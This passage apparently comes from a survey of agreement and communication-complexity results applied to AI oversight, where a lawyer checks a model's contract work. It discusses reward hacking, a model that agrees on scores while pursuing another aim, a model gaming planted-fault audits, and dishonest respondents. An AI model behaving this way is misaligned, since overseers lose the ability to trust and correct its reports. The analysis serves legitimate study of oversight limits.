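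If making the best decisions requires at least CC bits of communication, two parties who agree may earn as little as 2^(−CC/2), when the best decisions would earn about 1. Here CC is 20, which gives 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that, up to constant factors, parties whose agreement lasts never do worse than this. Agreement therefore retains some value in simple problems, but the guarantee shrinks exponentially as the required communication grows.

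Lasting agreement can take many rounds even on simple problems. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and they must decide which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. If Alice holds 400, Bob may hold 399, 400 or 401, so she puts the chance that the numbers are equal at 1.5/3.5, or 43 percent, and recommends "different". Only someone who holds 1 or 1,000 recommends "equal", because the other person could then hold only one different number.

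In the first round, both will almost certainly say "different", and they will be right about 57 percent of the time. Their answers rule out 1 and 1,000, so the range now runs from 2 to 999. Each further round rules out the two end numbers in the same way, and this continues for about 250 rounds on average, until one of them holds a number at either end of the range. Two bits would have been enough, because if each says whether their number is odd or even, the numbers are equal exactly when the answers match.

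### The coarsening protocol

"Odd" and "even" are coarse descriptions that leave out everything irrelevant to the decision. Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for such descriptions. It needs a complete table of the probability of each pair of observations and the value of each action.

Before the conversation, the algorithm chooses some sets of Alice's possible observations and some sets of Bob's. Alice and Bob then each report which of their own sets contain their observation. The decision-maker takes the action with the highest expected payoff given those reports.

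Suppose we replace every payoff in the table with its average over all the pairs of observations that would produce the same reports. The algorithm has to choose sets for which this averaging changes each action's contribution to the expected payoff by at most ε on every *block*, meaning any set of Alice's observations combined with any set of Bob's. About 1/ε² sets per party are enough, up to a constant factor.

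A conversation of k bits divides the table into at most 2^k blocks, one for each transcript, and leads to one action in each. Averaging therefore lowers the payoff of the best k-bit conversation by at most 2^k·ε. In the averaged table, the reports contain everything relevant, so acting on them does at least as well as that conversation. Acting on them has the same payoff in the real table, because the payoffs in the averaged table are averages of the real ones.

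If some k-bit protocol achieves an expected payoff of α, coarsening achieves at least α − δ, no matter how hard the k-bit protocol is to find. Coarsening uses on the order of 2^k·min(m, 2^k)/δ² bits, where m is the number of actions, regardless of how many observations are possible. Its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

The bound is still a poor practical guide. For the odd-or-even problem with δ = 0.1, it comes to 800 bits before the constant factor, although two bits would be enough. A party with a million possible observations could report exactly which one it saw in 20 bits. Some of this excess is probably unavoidable. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that any efficient method for finding perfect protocols must sometimes use on the order of 2^k bits, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

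The result matters more because it assumes little about the problem's structure. If the weak-learning condition holds for a decision problem, some short protocol must make nearly the best decisions. The odd-or-even problem shows that a short protocol can also exist where agreement is unreliable.

### When the overseer holds the missing piece

The coarsening protocol requires knowing the payoffs in advance, but often only the overseer knows what she values. Suppose the overseer is a patient, and a model that has studied her scans knows which of two treatments would save her hearing and which would save her voice. Only she knows which she would rather keep. Asked which treatment is better for her, she and the model may both say 50–50, as with the coins.

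This problem remains even when the respondent has good intentions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user with her own goals and private observations who consults several AI models. In one version, she reports in each round how much she expects each action to be worth to her. The paper assumes the substitutes condition, or a generalisation of it, to guarantee that even a perfectly aligned model could teach her the approximate worth of each action. The patient's problem violates the substitutes condition.

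A listener can do better by also asking experts to predict each other's reports. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which several experts must estimate the sum of some independent quantities, each with an average of zero. Each expert sees one private quantity and one that all of them share. Suppose there are two experts, their private quantities are 0.5 and 1.0, and the shared one is 0.3. They report 0.8 and 1.3, and the listener can't tell how much of each report is the shared part. But if the listener also asks the first expert to predict the second's report, the answer is 0.3, because the first expert knows only the shared part of it. The listener can then add the two reports and subtract the 0.3 that was counted twice, which gives the exact total, 1.8.

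The patient could ask which treatment would save her hearing, or tell the model whether keeping her hearing matters more to her. Either works, but only if she knows that this preference affects the answer. The lawyer may not know that the contract fixes a delivery month, in which case she has no reason to mention her promise. She could ask the model for a conditional answer, such as "there is a conflict if you promised March". This works well when only a few private facts could matter, but with 20 yes-or-no facts about her situation, a complete conditional answer might have to cover more than a million cases.

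## Agreement without a shared prior or unlimited computation

If each of a contract's 400 clauses can be sound or faulty, the contract has 2^400 possible states. The ideal agents in the agreement theorems assign a probability to each state and recompute their averages after every message. Neither a lawyer nor any model, however capable, can do this.

Aaronson therefore also studied agents with more modest abilities, who can work out the quantity in question for any single state and draw a state at random from any group in either party's initial partition. To estimate the chance that the contract is sound, Alice might draw 1,000 of the states she considers possible and count those in which it is sound. Her estimate will typically be off by one or two percentage points.

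### The knife-edge problem

An error of that size can make the exchange fail. Suppose Alice and Bob use the two-bit protocol with ε = 0.1, and the eavesdropper Charlie's estimate is 0.7. Alice should say "high" if her estimate is above 0.725 and "medium" if it is slightly lower. Her exact estimate is 0.7249, but her sample gives 0.7251, so she says "high". Bob assumes the message reflects her exact estimate, so he rules out every state in which that estimate would have been 0.725 or less, including the true one.

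A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. Telling 0.7249 from 0.725 takes on the order of 100 million draws, and the exact estimate could be even closer to the threshold. When the estimate lies on what Aaronson calls a "knife-edge" between two messages, Alice has to know it exactly.

Aaronson's solution is for both parties to add a little random noise to their estimates before they choose a message. If the noise is at most 0.005 in either direction, with small amounts more likely than large ones, Alice would say "high" 48 percent of the time with her exact estimate and 52 percent of the time with her sampled estimate. The sampling error therefore changes her behaviour only slightly, and Bob, who knows about the noise, now treats "high" as evidence rather than proof. Aaronson shows that agents with unlimited computing power still agree after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages when they add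 noise like this.

He also needs a standard for the bounded agents to meet, since agreement alone is too easy. He imagines a referee with unlimited computing power who sees everything the agents know and the full transcript. The agents pass if the referee can hardly do better than chance at telling whether they are bounded agents or ideal Bayesians.

Aaronson proved that agents can pass this test, but doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. To interpret Bob's last message, Alice samples possible states and considers what he would have said in each. That depends on how he would have interpreted her previous message, so for each state she must draw more samples from his point of view, then more from her own, and so on back to the start of the conversation. With ten samples at each step and 1,000 messages, that comes to 10^1000 states.

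The computation time in Aaronson's proof is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion. Even 2 to the power of a billion has about 300 million digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The running time does not depend on how much the agents know, so it is the same for a contract of ten clauses as for one of 400. Aaronson took this to suggest that complexity is not the main obstacle to agreement, though he called the procedure impractical and expected others to improve it considerably. The procedure also takes the agents' ability to make random draws as given, but a lawyer has no obvious way to draw at random from the states that are possible given a large language model's information.

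The calculation can also become harder as more parties join, as Hązła, Jadbabaie, Mossel and Rahimian showed in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (2019). In their model, each member of a network has a private clue about a yes-or-no question and repeatedly tells its neighbours which answer it considers likelier. Working out what an ideal Bayesian member would say is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems take exponential time. It is just as hard to tell whether a member should be almost certain of "yes" or almost certain of "no", so approximation doesn't help. The result concerns the worst case in large networks, so it would apply to a team of many AI agents but not to one lawyer questioning one model.

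### Agents with different priors

Aaronson's bounded agents still share a prior. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) lets each agent start from its own prior. N agents, some human and some AI, consider M tasks. Each task has at most D possible states and an objective that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents know each other's partitions and announce their expected scores in turn. They have reached agreement when, on every task, each pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1−δ.

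Nayebi measures how far apart two priors are by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. Suppose a lawyer gives an 80 percent probability to no fault, 10 percent to a fault in the first half and 10 percent to a fault in the second half, while a model gives them 60, 20 and 20 percent. The distance, written ν, is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is

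O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

The two terms correspond to two stages. The agents first exchange estimates until a single prior could account for all their current beliefs. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's protocol. For two agents, one task and ε = δ = 0.1, the first stage takes about 4D messages and the second about 1.3 million, ignoring the constant factor. If D is 2^400, the first stage takes about 10^121 messages.

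### Where the number of states comes in

The first term comes from counting the messages that surprise an agent. Each such message splits at least one group in the agent's partition, and an agent can make at most D−1 splits before it can distinguish all the states. N agents can therefore make fewer than ND splits in total. Nayebi argues that until the agents agree, a split happens at least once every N messages or so, even on an unfavourable network. Multiplying these gives a bound of roughly N²D messages per task.

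In the worst case, the first stage ends only when every agent knows the true state. But 400 bits are enough to describe the state of the contract, one for each clause, so agents who could directly report what they had read would need only a tiny fraction of 10^121 messages to pool their information.

The argument also assumes that if two agents disagree, one of them will soon hear something surprising. This is true when they share a prior, but can fail when they don't. Suppose neither the lawyer nor the model has read the contract, and they put the chance of no fault at 80 and 60 percent only because their priors differ. Each would announce the same number in every state, so neither would learn anything from the other's announcement. No other protocol would help, because they have no private information to exchange. Nayebi's definition of agreement uses each agent's own prior, so by that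 definition they never agree. The upper bound therefore needs a further condition, for example that the agents' combined information identifies the true state.

Nayebi's lower bounds don't depend on this argument. There are three, and each applies to a different set of protocols.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| All protocols | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) |
| Those that leave the agents' final beliefs closer together than their priors were, by a set factor | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) |
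| Those that build a common prior from a particular set of equations, using messages of limited strength | Ω(MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))) |

For two agents and ε = 0.1, the first bound is about 13 bits per task, ignoring constants. Nayebi concludes from the factor M that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list. Whether this follows depends on how many values there are and who has to communicate them. A million separate values would take about 13 million bits (less than two megabytes). A computer can send that almost instantly, but a person supplying one bit per second would need five months, working nonstop. The bound is also for the worst case, and values that overlap could take fewer bits. Nayebi's stronger claim, that encoding human values takes exponentially many bits, requires an exponentially large number of values.

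The second bound adds little to the first, because ν is at most 1 in this result. Only the third includes D, and it requires that no single bit of a message be more than a fixed number of times as likely in one state as in another. Nayebi defends this requirement as realistic because people and machines usually change their minds gradually. But an honest model would never say "clauses 31 and 207 conflict" in a state where they don't, so there is no limit on how much likelier that message is in one state than in another. The third bound therefore doesn't apply to a lawyer who asks for facts and gets definite answers.

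Structure in the task can also make D much smaller. If the answer and all the evidence depend on only three yes-or-no features of a contract, there are eight states to consider, and 4D is 32. Nayebi recommends protocols that exploit such structure. He argues that "No-Free-Lunch" still leaves workable options, but that they must be chosen wisely. In a separate paper, he sets out one of his choices, a small set of values for *corrigibility*, meaning roughly that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown.

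### Whether agreement on a score is enough

Nayebi presents this kind of agreement as a formal version of AI alignment. However, all the agents in his framework use the same objective for a given task and could score any state they were shown. They disagree only about which state they are in. Suppose a lawyer thinks a harsh penalty clause is unfair and the model thinks it is good business. To fit their disagreement into the framework, we have to treat it as uncertainty about some further fact, such as what the client would want on reflection. People who disagree about what matters may not accept that any such fact exists.

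Agreement also doesn't determine what the model will do. A model could report the same expected score as the lawyer and then draft the contract to serve some other aim. Nayebi assumes honest agents because he is describing a best case, which is a good defence of the first lower bound, since that bound covers every protocol. The defence works less well for the bound that includes D, because real parties can avoid that bound by giving definite answers.

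Another objection is that an average score leaves out too much for someone who has to make a decision. Nayebi replies that the objective could instead be 1 in states where a particular action is best and 0 elsewhere, so the agents would be agreeing on the probability that the action is best. He leaves open whether agents could communicate less by agreeing only on specific measures of risk.

### Bounded agents and rare disasters

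Nayebi also gives his agents limited computing power. They can score any single state and draw samples from each other's priors, and they add noise to their messages as Aaronson's agents do. Nayebi's proof that the agents converge does not work if every amount of noise within its range is equally likely.

For these agents, D moves into the exponent of the upper bound. A task whose number of states is already exponential in the length of its description could then take doubly exponential time. Even without the D term, the bound is enormous. Nayebi gives an example where two agents share a prior, have one task, and need only agree within 1/2 with probability 1/2. They must also be hard to distinguish from ideal Bayesians, by a similarly loose standard. His bound on the number of samples and evaluations has about 19 trillion digits.

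One procedure might need that many, but a better one might need far fewer. Nayebi does prove one lower bound for bounded agents, which applies to any protocol based on the same kind of nested sampling. Some pairs of agents whose priors are a distance ν apart must draw on the order of 1/ν samples before they send their first message, because the priors may differ only on a very rare state that a sample is unlikely to include. If a state has a probability of one in a million, 100,000 draws have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it. Nayebi also considers priors that differ by about e^(−D). With 100 states, the agents would need more than 10^43 samples.

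He concludes from this that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and few samples. Rare states with high losses will get too little coverage, so he recommends that overseers focus on the cases that matter most for safety rather than try to cover everything evenly. They could deliberately search for failures and set a separate ε and δ for each critical type of case. A lawyer might demand much closer agreement on liability clauses than on delivery addresses.

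The advice is sound, but the theorem doesn't quite prove that reward hacking is inevitable. It shows that random sampling misses rare states. A reward-hacking system also has to reach those states more often than chance would suggest, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

The example also shows a weakness in the standard of agreement. Scores run from 0 to 1, so if two priors differ by one in a million, the expected scores computed from them can't differ by more than that. The two agents therefore agree to within far less than 0.1 before they exchange any messages. They can meet the standard without ever mentioning the rare state, even if that state would bankrupt the company.

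Rescaling losses to fit between 0 and 1 has a similar effect. Suppose ordinary drafting mistakes cost up to $10,000 and the worst possible fault costs $10 million. If the worst fault counts as 1, all the ordinary mistakes lie within 0.001 of each other, and agreement within 0.1 gives no information about them. The agents could instead estimate the probability of the worst fault directly, which Nayebi's framework allows. But if that probability is about one in a million, ε has to be even smaller, and the second term of his upper bound rises above 10^16 messages even for two agents and δ = 0.1.

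### Calibration in place of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* also assumes no common prior, but its bound doesn't include D. The main difference is that the parties, as in *Collaborative Prediction*, face a long series of cases and learn the outcome of each.

Suppose a dispatcher and a model predict every morning whether the day's delivery will be late. The model has traffic and weather data, and the dispatcher knows the drivers. They count as agreeing if their estimates are within 10 percentage points of each other. One morning the model starts by estimating a 70 percent chance that the delivery will be late. The dispatcher knows that the best driver is on duty and says 40 percent. The model replies with 45 percent, which is close enough to end the conversation. In the evening both learn whether the delivery was late.

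The model chose 45 on the basis of its record. Perhaps it used to say 50 in the third round after the dispatcher had said 40, and on those days only 45 percent of deliveries were late. It has corrected for this. The general requirement is called *conversation calibration*. Take all the days on which the dispatcher said 40 percent in the second round and the model said 45 in the third. On those days, 45 percent of deliveries should have been late. The model is conversation-calibrated if the same is true for each of its rounds and every pair of numbers. In symbols, for every round k and all values v and v′,

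sum of (v − outcome) = 0

where the sum covers the days on which the model said v in round k and the dispatcher had said v′ just before. The requirement for the dispatcher is the same with the roles reversed.

An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior meets this requirement, but much simpler reasoners can too, because the requirement involves only the last two numbers, not the whole conversation. If estimates are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 121 possible pairs in each round but about 26 billion possible conversations of ten rounds. The paper shows how to efficiently convert any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation-calibrated whoever it talks to. The converted model opens with the original model's prediction.

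If both parties are conversation-calibrated and the series of days is long enough, they agree within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that means at most 1,000 rounds on 90 percent of days, the same as Aaronson's bound for ideal Bayesians.

The proof uses the average squared error of the predictions. Suppose that on 100 days the dispatcher said 40 percent and the model then said 60. Since the model is calibrated, 60 of the deliveries were late. The dispatcher's average squared error on those days is 0.28 and the model's is 0.24. The drop of 0.04 is the square of the gap between their estimates. So whenever two calibrated parties disagree by more than ε, the next estimate lowers the average squared error on those days by more than ε². Each round in which they disagree by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of all days therefore lowers the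 overall average by more than δε². As in Aaronson's proof, the average stays between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

Part of this argument holds even if the dispatcher is stubborn or careless. A calibrated model's next estimate is, on average, at least as accurate as the dispatcher's last one. The dispatcher's replies may be less accurate than the estimates they respond to, so the two may never agree, but the overseer could still do well by following the model's latest estimate.

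### What the outcomes provide

In the classical theorems, Alice uses the common prior to work out what evidence could have led Bob to say 40 percent. In the calibrated version, she looks up how often the event happened when he said 40 percent in the past. She doesn't need to know his partition or how he reasons, and nobody has to assume that the prior matches the world, because the record consists of actual outcomes. Nayebi writes that his framework can incorporate protocols of this kind, but in its first stage the parties try to create a shared starting point through conversation alone, without any record of outcomes.

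The guarantee holds on average over many days, so it doesn't rule out a serious mistake on any particular day. Mistakes on a type of case that comes up once a decade would barely affect that average.

The larger problem is that overseers often never learn the outcome. A conflict between two clauses may come to light years later in court, or never. If the lawyer records her own approval as the outcome, the model can become perfectly calibrated to her approval. Its "90 percent" will then mean that she approves such contracts nine times in ten, and the two will quickly agree on whether she will approve a contract, not on whether its clauses conflict.

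She could plant faults in some contracts and test how well the model's estimates match them. But a model that can tell planted faults from real ones could be calibrated on the planted faults and badly wrong about the real ones. The theorem gives no guarantee for cases whose outcomes nobody checks.

Random audits avoid this problem because the model can't know in advance which contracts she will check. But suppose she approves 1,000 contracts a year and fully audits 50 of them. If comparing every pair of clauses takes 1,330 hours per contract, the audits will take 66,500 hours. The 50 results would still be too few to provide one for each of the 121 pairs of estimates in a single round.

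## How many bits a question and its answer must take

The lawyer often wants a definite answer rather than an estimate when she asks a question such as whether her copy of the contract is identical to the model's. The minimum number of bits she and the model must exchange to reach that answer depends on how the relevant facts are divided between them, and computer scientists can often calculate it.

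Researchers usually study how many bits two parties must exchange using a framework that Andrew Yao introduced in 1979. One party holds an input x, the other holds an input y, and they want to compute f(x, y), where both know the function f. They agree on a protocol in advance and then send each other bits. Each message can depend only on the sender's own input and the messages so far. In Braverman's *Communication and information complexity* (2022), the parties have unlimited computing power and care only about sending as few bits as possible. A protocol is measured by the most bits it uses on any pair of inputs.

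### The counting limit and the table of inputs

A transcript of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b cases, because there are only 2^b such transcripts. After ten yes-or-no answers, the lawyer can reach one of at most 1,024 conclusions. The contract has 2^400 possible states, so the model needs at least 400 bits to report some of them, whatever the lawyer asks.

Counting the possible answers doesn't help much with a yes-or-no question, which has only two. Theorists instead draw a table with a row for each x and a column for each y, and write f(x, y) in each cell. Before the first message, an eavesdropper who knows the protocol can't rule out any cell. Each message from the lawyer depends on her input and not on the model's, so it can rule out only rows, and each message from the model can likewise rule out only columns. The remaining cells therefore form a *rectangle*, which means every combination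 of some set of rows with some set of columns. The rows and columns need not be adjacent.

Suppose the lawyer and the model each hold two bits and need to determine whether their pairs match. In a protocol from *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, the lawyer sends her first bit. If the model's first bit is different, the model reports the mismatch and the exchange ends. Otherwise it confirms that the first bits match, she sends her second bit, and the model sends back the answer. Each number in the table below stands for one transcript.

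| Lawyer's bits | Model has 00 | Model has 01 | Model has 10 | Model has 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 01 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

Transcripts 3 and 6 cover four cells each. The eavesdropper can't tell which of the four is the true cell, but "different" is the right answer in all of them. If a protocol never makes a mistake, each of its rectangles must contain only one answer. A function therefore takes many bits of communication if its table can't be cut into a few such rectangles.

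### Comparing two documents

Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether two inputs are identical *Equality*. If each copy of the contract is n bits long, the lawyer can send her whole copy and the model can reply with one bit, for a total of n + 1 bits. No protocol that is always right can use fewer. The proof in Leach's *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) uses only the mixing of rows and columns.

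There are 2^n cases in which both parties hold the same document. Suppose two of these cases, one in which both hold x and one in which both hold z, led to the same transcript. If the lawyer instead holds x and the model holds z, then at every step she has the same document and has seen the same messages as in the first case, so she sends the same reply. The model likewise sends what it would have sent in the second case. The transcript is therefore the same again, and the parties wrongly conclude that their documents match.

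The 2^n matching cases therefore need 2^n different transcripts, and the answer "different" needs at least one more. Since n bits allow only 2^n transcripts, some pair of documents must take n + 1 bits. The matching cases form a *fooling set*, a collection in which no two cases can share a transcript. A contract with 400 clauses of about 300 characters each is roughly a million bits long, so comparing two copies with certainty means exchanging about that many bits.

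Many other functions require nearly as much communication. Aaronson notes that two parties with n bits each must exchange on the order of n bits to approximate a random function to within 1/10. The number of bits they need just to agree with each other doesn't depend on n.

### Random fingerprints

If the lawyer accepts a small chance of error, comparing the copies takes only on the order of log n bits. As Braverman explains, the parties can compare short *hashes*, or fingerprints, of their inputs.

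One way to make a fingerprint is to read the whole contract as a single number. The lawyer picks a prime at random from the first 100 million primes, divides her number by it, and sends the prime and the remainder. The model divides its own number by the same prime and replies whether the remainders match. The prime and the remainder take at most 31 bits each and the reply takes one, so the exchange takes at most 63 bits.

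Identical copies always pass this test, while different copies pass only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference is less than 2 to the power of a million and every prime is at least 2, so fewer than a million different primes can divide it. The chance of picking one of them is below 1 percent, and repeating the test with a second prime brings it below one in 10,000. This holds for every pair of documents, as long as nobody who altered a copy knew the prime beforehand.

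### What a question is worth

Now suppose the model knows n yes-or-no facts about the contract and the lawyer needs one of them, but only she knows which one. This is the *Index* problem. If she can ask, she needs log n bits to name the fact and the model needs one bit to answer. With 1,048,576 facts, the total is 21 bits.

If the model must instead write a report before it knows what she needs, an error-free report takes n bits. With fewer bits, there are fewer possible reports than possible sets of facts, so two different sets lead to the same report. If she needs a fact on which those two sets differ, she will get it wrong in one of the two cases.

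Allowing some errors doesn't shorten the report much. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* considers facts that are as unpredictable as coin flips and a lawyer who is equally likely to need any of them. If the report is a tenth as long as the full list of facts, she will be wrong at least one time in eight. Summaries of real contracts are more accurate for their length, because many facts follow from others and lawyers tend to ask about the same things. The bound matters most for unusual needs, such as checking the contract against a promise she made by telephone.

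### A better question than the obvious one

The information theorist Alon Orlitsky studied an example in which the wording of the question matters a great deal. Rajsbaum (2021) presents it in the slides *Alice and Bob Communication Complexity and Privacy under dependent inputs*. A sports league has 65,536 teams. Bob knows which two teams played and wants to know which one won. Alice knows only the winner.

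If only Alice can speak, she needs 16 bits, because each team needs its own message. Any two teams might have played each other, and if they shared a message, Bob couldn't tell which of them had won. If Bob asks the obvious question, "Did team 40,213 win?", the exchange takes 17 bits, 16 for him to name the team and one for Alice to reply.

Bob can do much better by writing the two teams' numbers in binary, with 16 digits each. The numbers differ in at least one position. He sends one such position, which takes four bits, and Alice replies with the winner's digit in that position. Bob learns the winner from five bits in total.

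Orlitsky proved that conversation can never save more than it does in the league example. If the best conversation takes b bits, a single message of at most 2^(b−1) bits can replace it. For b = 5, that limit is 16 bits, which is exactly what Alice needs if she sends a single message.

A slightly weaker limit of 2^b has a short proof. A b-bit conversation has at most 2^b possible transcripts. For each one, Alice writes 1 if her side is what she would have said and 0 if it isn't. She sends this list to Bob, who looks for a transcript marked 1 in which his side is also what he would have said. The only such transcript is the conversation they would have had, and Bob reads the answer from it.

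Interaction can therefore reduce the number of bits exchanged at most exponentially. For example, a 30-bit conversation might replace a report of 2^29 bits, or about 67 megabytes.

Conversation saves bits in the league example because Bob has narrowed the winner down to two teams, while Alice has to consider 65,535 possible losers. When both parties are about equally uncertain about what the other knows, a single message needs at most twice as many bits as the best conversation, plus one.

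Orlitsky also showed that when the listener wants to learn everything the speaker knows, one question and one answer take at most three bits more than four times what the best conversation takes. More messages can still help a little, and the second part of Orlitsky's *Worst-case interactive communication* (1991) is subtitled "Two messages are not optimal".

Answering several questions together can also save bits. Suppose five teams, numbered 0 to 4, stand in a ring and play only their neighbours. Bob knows who played in each match, and Alice needs three different messages to tell him who won one. Two matches handled separately need nine combinations of messages, but five messages are enough if Alice handles them together. She doubles the first winner's number, adds the second winner's, and sends the remainder after division by five. The four possible results always give different remainders,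 so Bob can tell who won both matches.

### Checking a private list of forbidden actions

Suppose the model has taken many actions on the company's behalf, and the lawyer has a private list of actions the model must not take. She wants to know whether the model took any action on her list. This is the *Disjointness* problem, where n is the number of possible actions.

Without randomness, the problem takes n + 1 bits, the same as Equality. The fooling set pairs each possible set of actions with a list that forbids every action outside it. If two of these pairs led to the same transcript, swapping their lists would leave the transcript unchanged. In at least one of the swapped pairs, the model would have taken an action on the lawyer's list, and the protocol would miss it.

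Fingerprints don't solve this problem, because any protocol needs on the order of n bits even if it can be wrong a quarter of the time. Braverman traces this result to the 1980s. In the hard cases, each action is equally likely to be one the model took, one the lawyer forbids, or neither, but never both. Then, half the time, one action chosen at random is changed to be both taken and forbidden. With a million possible actions, checking 10,000 at random would find that violation only 1 percent of the time, and the theorem rules out any other method that uses far fewer than n bits.

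These cases are deliberately difficult. If the lawyer forbids only 20 of the million actions, she can name them all in 400 bits and let the model answer. She could also send a much longer list by computer in a fraction of a second. The bound therefore matters mainly when she wants to keep a long list private, or when the list isn't written down because it consists of everything she would object to if she saw it.

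The two parties can also use fewer bits if their sets have a useful structure. Suppose both know which of 1,024 people are acquainted. Alice has a group in which everyone knows everyone else, Bob has a group of mutual strangers, and they want to know whether anyone is in both groups. If someone in Alice's group knows fewer than half of the people, she names that person. If Bob has that person too, the groups overlap. Otherwise, they can rule out everyone that person doesn't know, which removes at least half of the people. If Alice has nobody to name, Bob names someone in his group who knows at least half of the people, and unless Alice has that person too, they can rule out everyone that person knows. If Bob has nobody to name either, the groups don't overlap. Repeating this with the remaining people takes at most ten rounds and fewer than 250 bits, whereas a single message could take on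 the order of 1,024 bits.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Sometimes the lawyer can't ask her second question until she has the answer to the first. Suppose she holds a framework agreement and the model holds a schedule to it, each with n entries. Each entry refers to an entry in the other document. She starts at entry 1 of her document and wants to know which entry she reaches after following k references. This is the *pointer chasing* problem.

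If the parties take turns following a reference and sending the next entry number, they need k messages and about k·log n bits. For ten steps through documents with 1,048,576 entries each, that comes to 200 bits.

With only nine messages, the number of bits required rises sharply. Suppose the lawyer needs only the first bit of the final entry number. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves that finding it without randomness takes at least n/8 bits, or 131,072 in this example. With randomness, the parties can begin by exchanging a random sample of their entries, then skip a message if the trail reaches an entry they both know.

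Even so, *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) proves that a dialogue of nine messages needs on the order of n/k + k bits, or about 100,000 here, ignoring constants. The bound holds even for an average pair of random documents, so it doesn't depend on a few unusually difficult cases.

A tenth message therefore saves a great many bits, but further messages would save few. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the parties need on the order of k·log(n/k) bits even if they can send as many messages as they like. It also shows that on very long trails, with k above about the square root of n, having one message too few adds little to the total.

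These results are consistent with Orlitsky's finding that one question and one answer are nearly enough, because in his problem the listener must learn everything the speaker knows, which takes many bits however many messages they exchange. In pointer chasing, the listener wants one small fact, and follow-up questions let her avoid almost everything else. A lawyer who sends the model a fixed questionnaire gives up this advantage.

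### Messages between parties with different priors

So far, both parties have used a code they agreed on in advance. In ordinary conversation, people also leave out whatever they expect the listener to guess. If two people rank the possible meanings in the same order of probability, the speaker can convey the nth most likely meaning just by saying "n". But as Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011) point out in *Compression without a common prior*, even a slight difference between the two rankings could make the listener misunderstand every message.

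Two priors are *α-close* if neither gives any meaning more than α times the probability that the other gives it. Suppose a lawyer gives three meanings probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent, and a model gives them 60, 20 and 20 percent. Their priors are 2-close because the two probabilities for each meaning differ by at most a factor of 2.

In this scheme, the speaker and listener share a randomly generated dictionary that gives every meaning one codeword of each length. Short codewords have many meanings, and the listener picks whichever she thinks is likeliest. The speaker therefore uses the shortest codeword for which the intended meaning is, by the speaker's own prior, more than α² times as likely as any other meaning of that codeword. The listener might consider the intended meaning up to α times less likely than the speaker does, and another meaning up to α times more likely. Even then,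 the intended meaning is the likeliest by her prior, so she always understands the message correctly.

The average message takes at most H + 2·log α + 2 bits, where H is the *entropy* of the speaker's prior, roughly the average number of bits needed if the listener has the same prior. That is at most four bits more than H for 2-close priors (α = 2) and 22 bits more for α = 1,024. If the intended meaning has probability p, fewer than α²/p other meanings are likely enough to cause confusion, so a random codeword a little longer than log(α²/p) bits probably doesn't belong to any of them.

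Ambiguity makes these short messages possible. If there are a million possible meanings and each codeword stands for only one, some meanings will take about 19 bits even when both parties are certain what the speaker will say.

*The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) proves that about 2·log α extra bits are nearly unavoidable if only the speaker can talk and the listener must never be wrong. For α = 1,024, allowing a 1 percent chance of error reduces the number of extra bits from 22 to about 18. Letting the listener say when she has heard enough reduces it to roughly log α, or ten. The known schemes that do without the shared random dictionary, such as the one in Haramaty and Sudan's *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012), need many more extra bits.

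The speaker still has to guess α. If the guess is too low, the lawyer may settle on the wrong meaning and have no sign of the mistake. If she gives zero probability to something the model considers possible, no value of α is high enough. Juba and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all misunderstandings as equally bad, although some are much worse than others.

### Cooperation, effort and understanding

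Every protocol in this section relies on an honest respondent. If Alice sends the wrong digit in the league example, Bob concludes that the losing team won, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong. The lower bounds still hold when the respondent is dishonest, since dishonesty can't reduce the number of bits needed to get the right answer. Theorists have proved separate limits for untrusted provers who can send only a few bits.

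The bounds also don't count the effort of finding a good question. Bedaywi and colleagues point out that a party with n possible observations has 2^n ways to choose which ones lead to a "yes". With 400 possible observations, there are too many of these one-bit rules for anyone to try them all.

A short message can also be hard to understand. Naming two conflicting clauses takes 17 bits, but the lawyer might need an afternoon to see why they conflict. She can use the 63-bit fingerprint to learn that two copies of a contract differ, but not where they differ or whether the difference matters.

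*Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) considers a more extreme case, in which a user and a server have no common language. Earlier work had shown that the user can still achieve a goal if the server is helpful and the user can sense progress towards it. A lawyer can sense progress when trying to get two delivery dates to match, but she may have no such signal when trying to find out whether a penalty clause would ruin the company.

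## Inquiry dialogues and their soundness and completeness proofs

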